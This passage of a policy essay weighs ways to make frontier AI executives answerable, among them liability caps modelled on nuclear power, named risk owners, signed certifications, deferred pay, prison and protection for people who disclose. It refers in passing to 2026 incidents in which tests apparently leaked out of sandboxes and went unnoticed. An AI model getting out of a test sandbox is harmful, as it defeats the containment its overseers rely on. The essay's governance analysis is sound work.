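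Holding directors personally liable for releasing an inadequately tested model would require someone to define adequate testing. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers they assessed scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could check. Until someone sets such standards, a court would have to decide afterwards whether a director had tested enough, and even a careful director could not know in advance.

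Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, another industry that could cause more damage than it could pay for. America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a reactor accident at the insurance available to the industry, so that victims get paid quickly. They suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers' safety practices and offer a similar cap to those that take part. Insurers would then have a financial reason to inspect developers. But a cap also leaves the developer with less to lose, and Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that it does nothing to reduce the danger itself. Reactor operators also face inspections and licensing requirements, which have no equivalent for frontier developers in the United States.

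### Ways of making someone answerable

The simplest design is to name one executive for each serious risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls this person the "risk owner", whom the board oversees and independent auditors can challenge. Evidence from British finance shows that naming people clarifies who was responsible, but not that it prevents harm. Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Officer, and its tests still leaked. The auditors may be the more valuable part of the proposal. While gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its own search had missed.

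A signed certification would go further by having an executive personally state that the company had done certain things before a release or a dangerous test. Since 2002, American law has required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts, and those who knowingly sign a false statement can go to prison. Kierans and colleagues propose certifying the developer, which is weaker because no individual signs.

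The danger is that an executive's signature could give no real assurance, like the letter in which TSB's supplier said it was confident. A useful certificate would list checks that either happened or did not. Anthropic now asks partners to verify before every test that the sandbox is sealed, and to confirm that the task can be solved. An executive could certify both checks, and a false certification would be easier to prove than a careless judgment.

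Deferred pay deals with part of the wealth problem, because the company already holds the money. Australia's accountability regime for banks uses it, and British banking regulators have similar rules, but none of the three state AI laws appears to. If an executive had $10 million held back for five years, a finding that they had skipped a required test could cost them half of it without a trial. If the deferred pay is in company shares, the executive gains when a quick release raises the share price. Deferring cash instead would avoid that. The best support for deferred pay is indirect. The New England bankers with more of their own money at risk made safer loans, but they stood to lose nearly everything they owned, rather than only their deferred pay.

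The threat of prison applies to directors regardless of wealth, and they cannot transfer a sentence to an insurer. But prison terms have an upper limit too, so they cannot keep increasing with the size of a catastrophe. Korea's experience also gives little reason to expect quick results from threatening chief executives over accidents they did not know about. Punishing deliberate concealment is easier to defend, as in Joe Sullivan's conviction over the Uber breach. A prosecutor can use messages and records to prove that someone lied to an investigator, but experts would disagree about whether an executive took enough care with a new kind of model.

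The last design protects people who report early. SB 53 shields safety staff from retaliation. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% for its own promises, which include anonymous reporting and a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer, and gave OpenAI 25%. Protection could also extend to managers and companies, as Arlen and Kraakman argue for reducing penalties for those who look for misconduct and report it.

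The events of July 2026 are good evidence for protecting people from prosecution when their company discloses an incident. Anthropic's incidents went back to January and its victims had not noticed them, and it began to look only because OpenAI had disclosed its own. If OpenAI's executives had faced prosecution within days of that disclosure, lawyers at other companies might well have advised against searching 141,006 test runs for similar incidents. The protection should not cover someone who hides an incident, or who learns of one and lets the tests carry on unchanged. It would probably have to cover the OpenAI staff who misjudged the alert on 27 June, because otherwise the next person who sees one might not report it.
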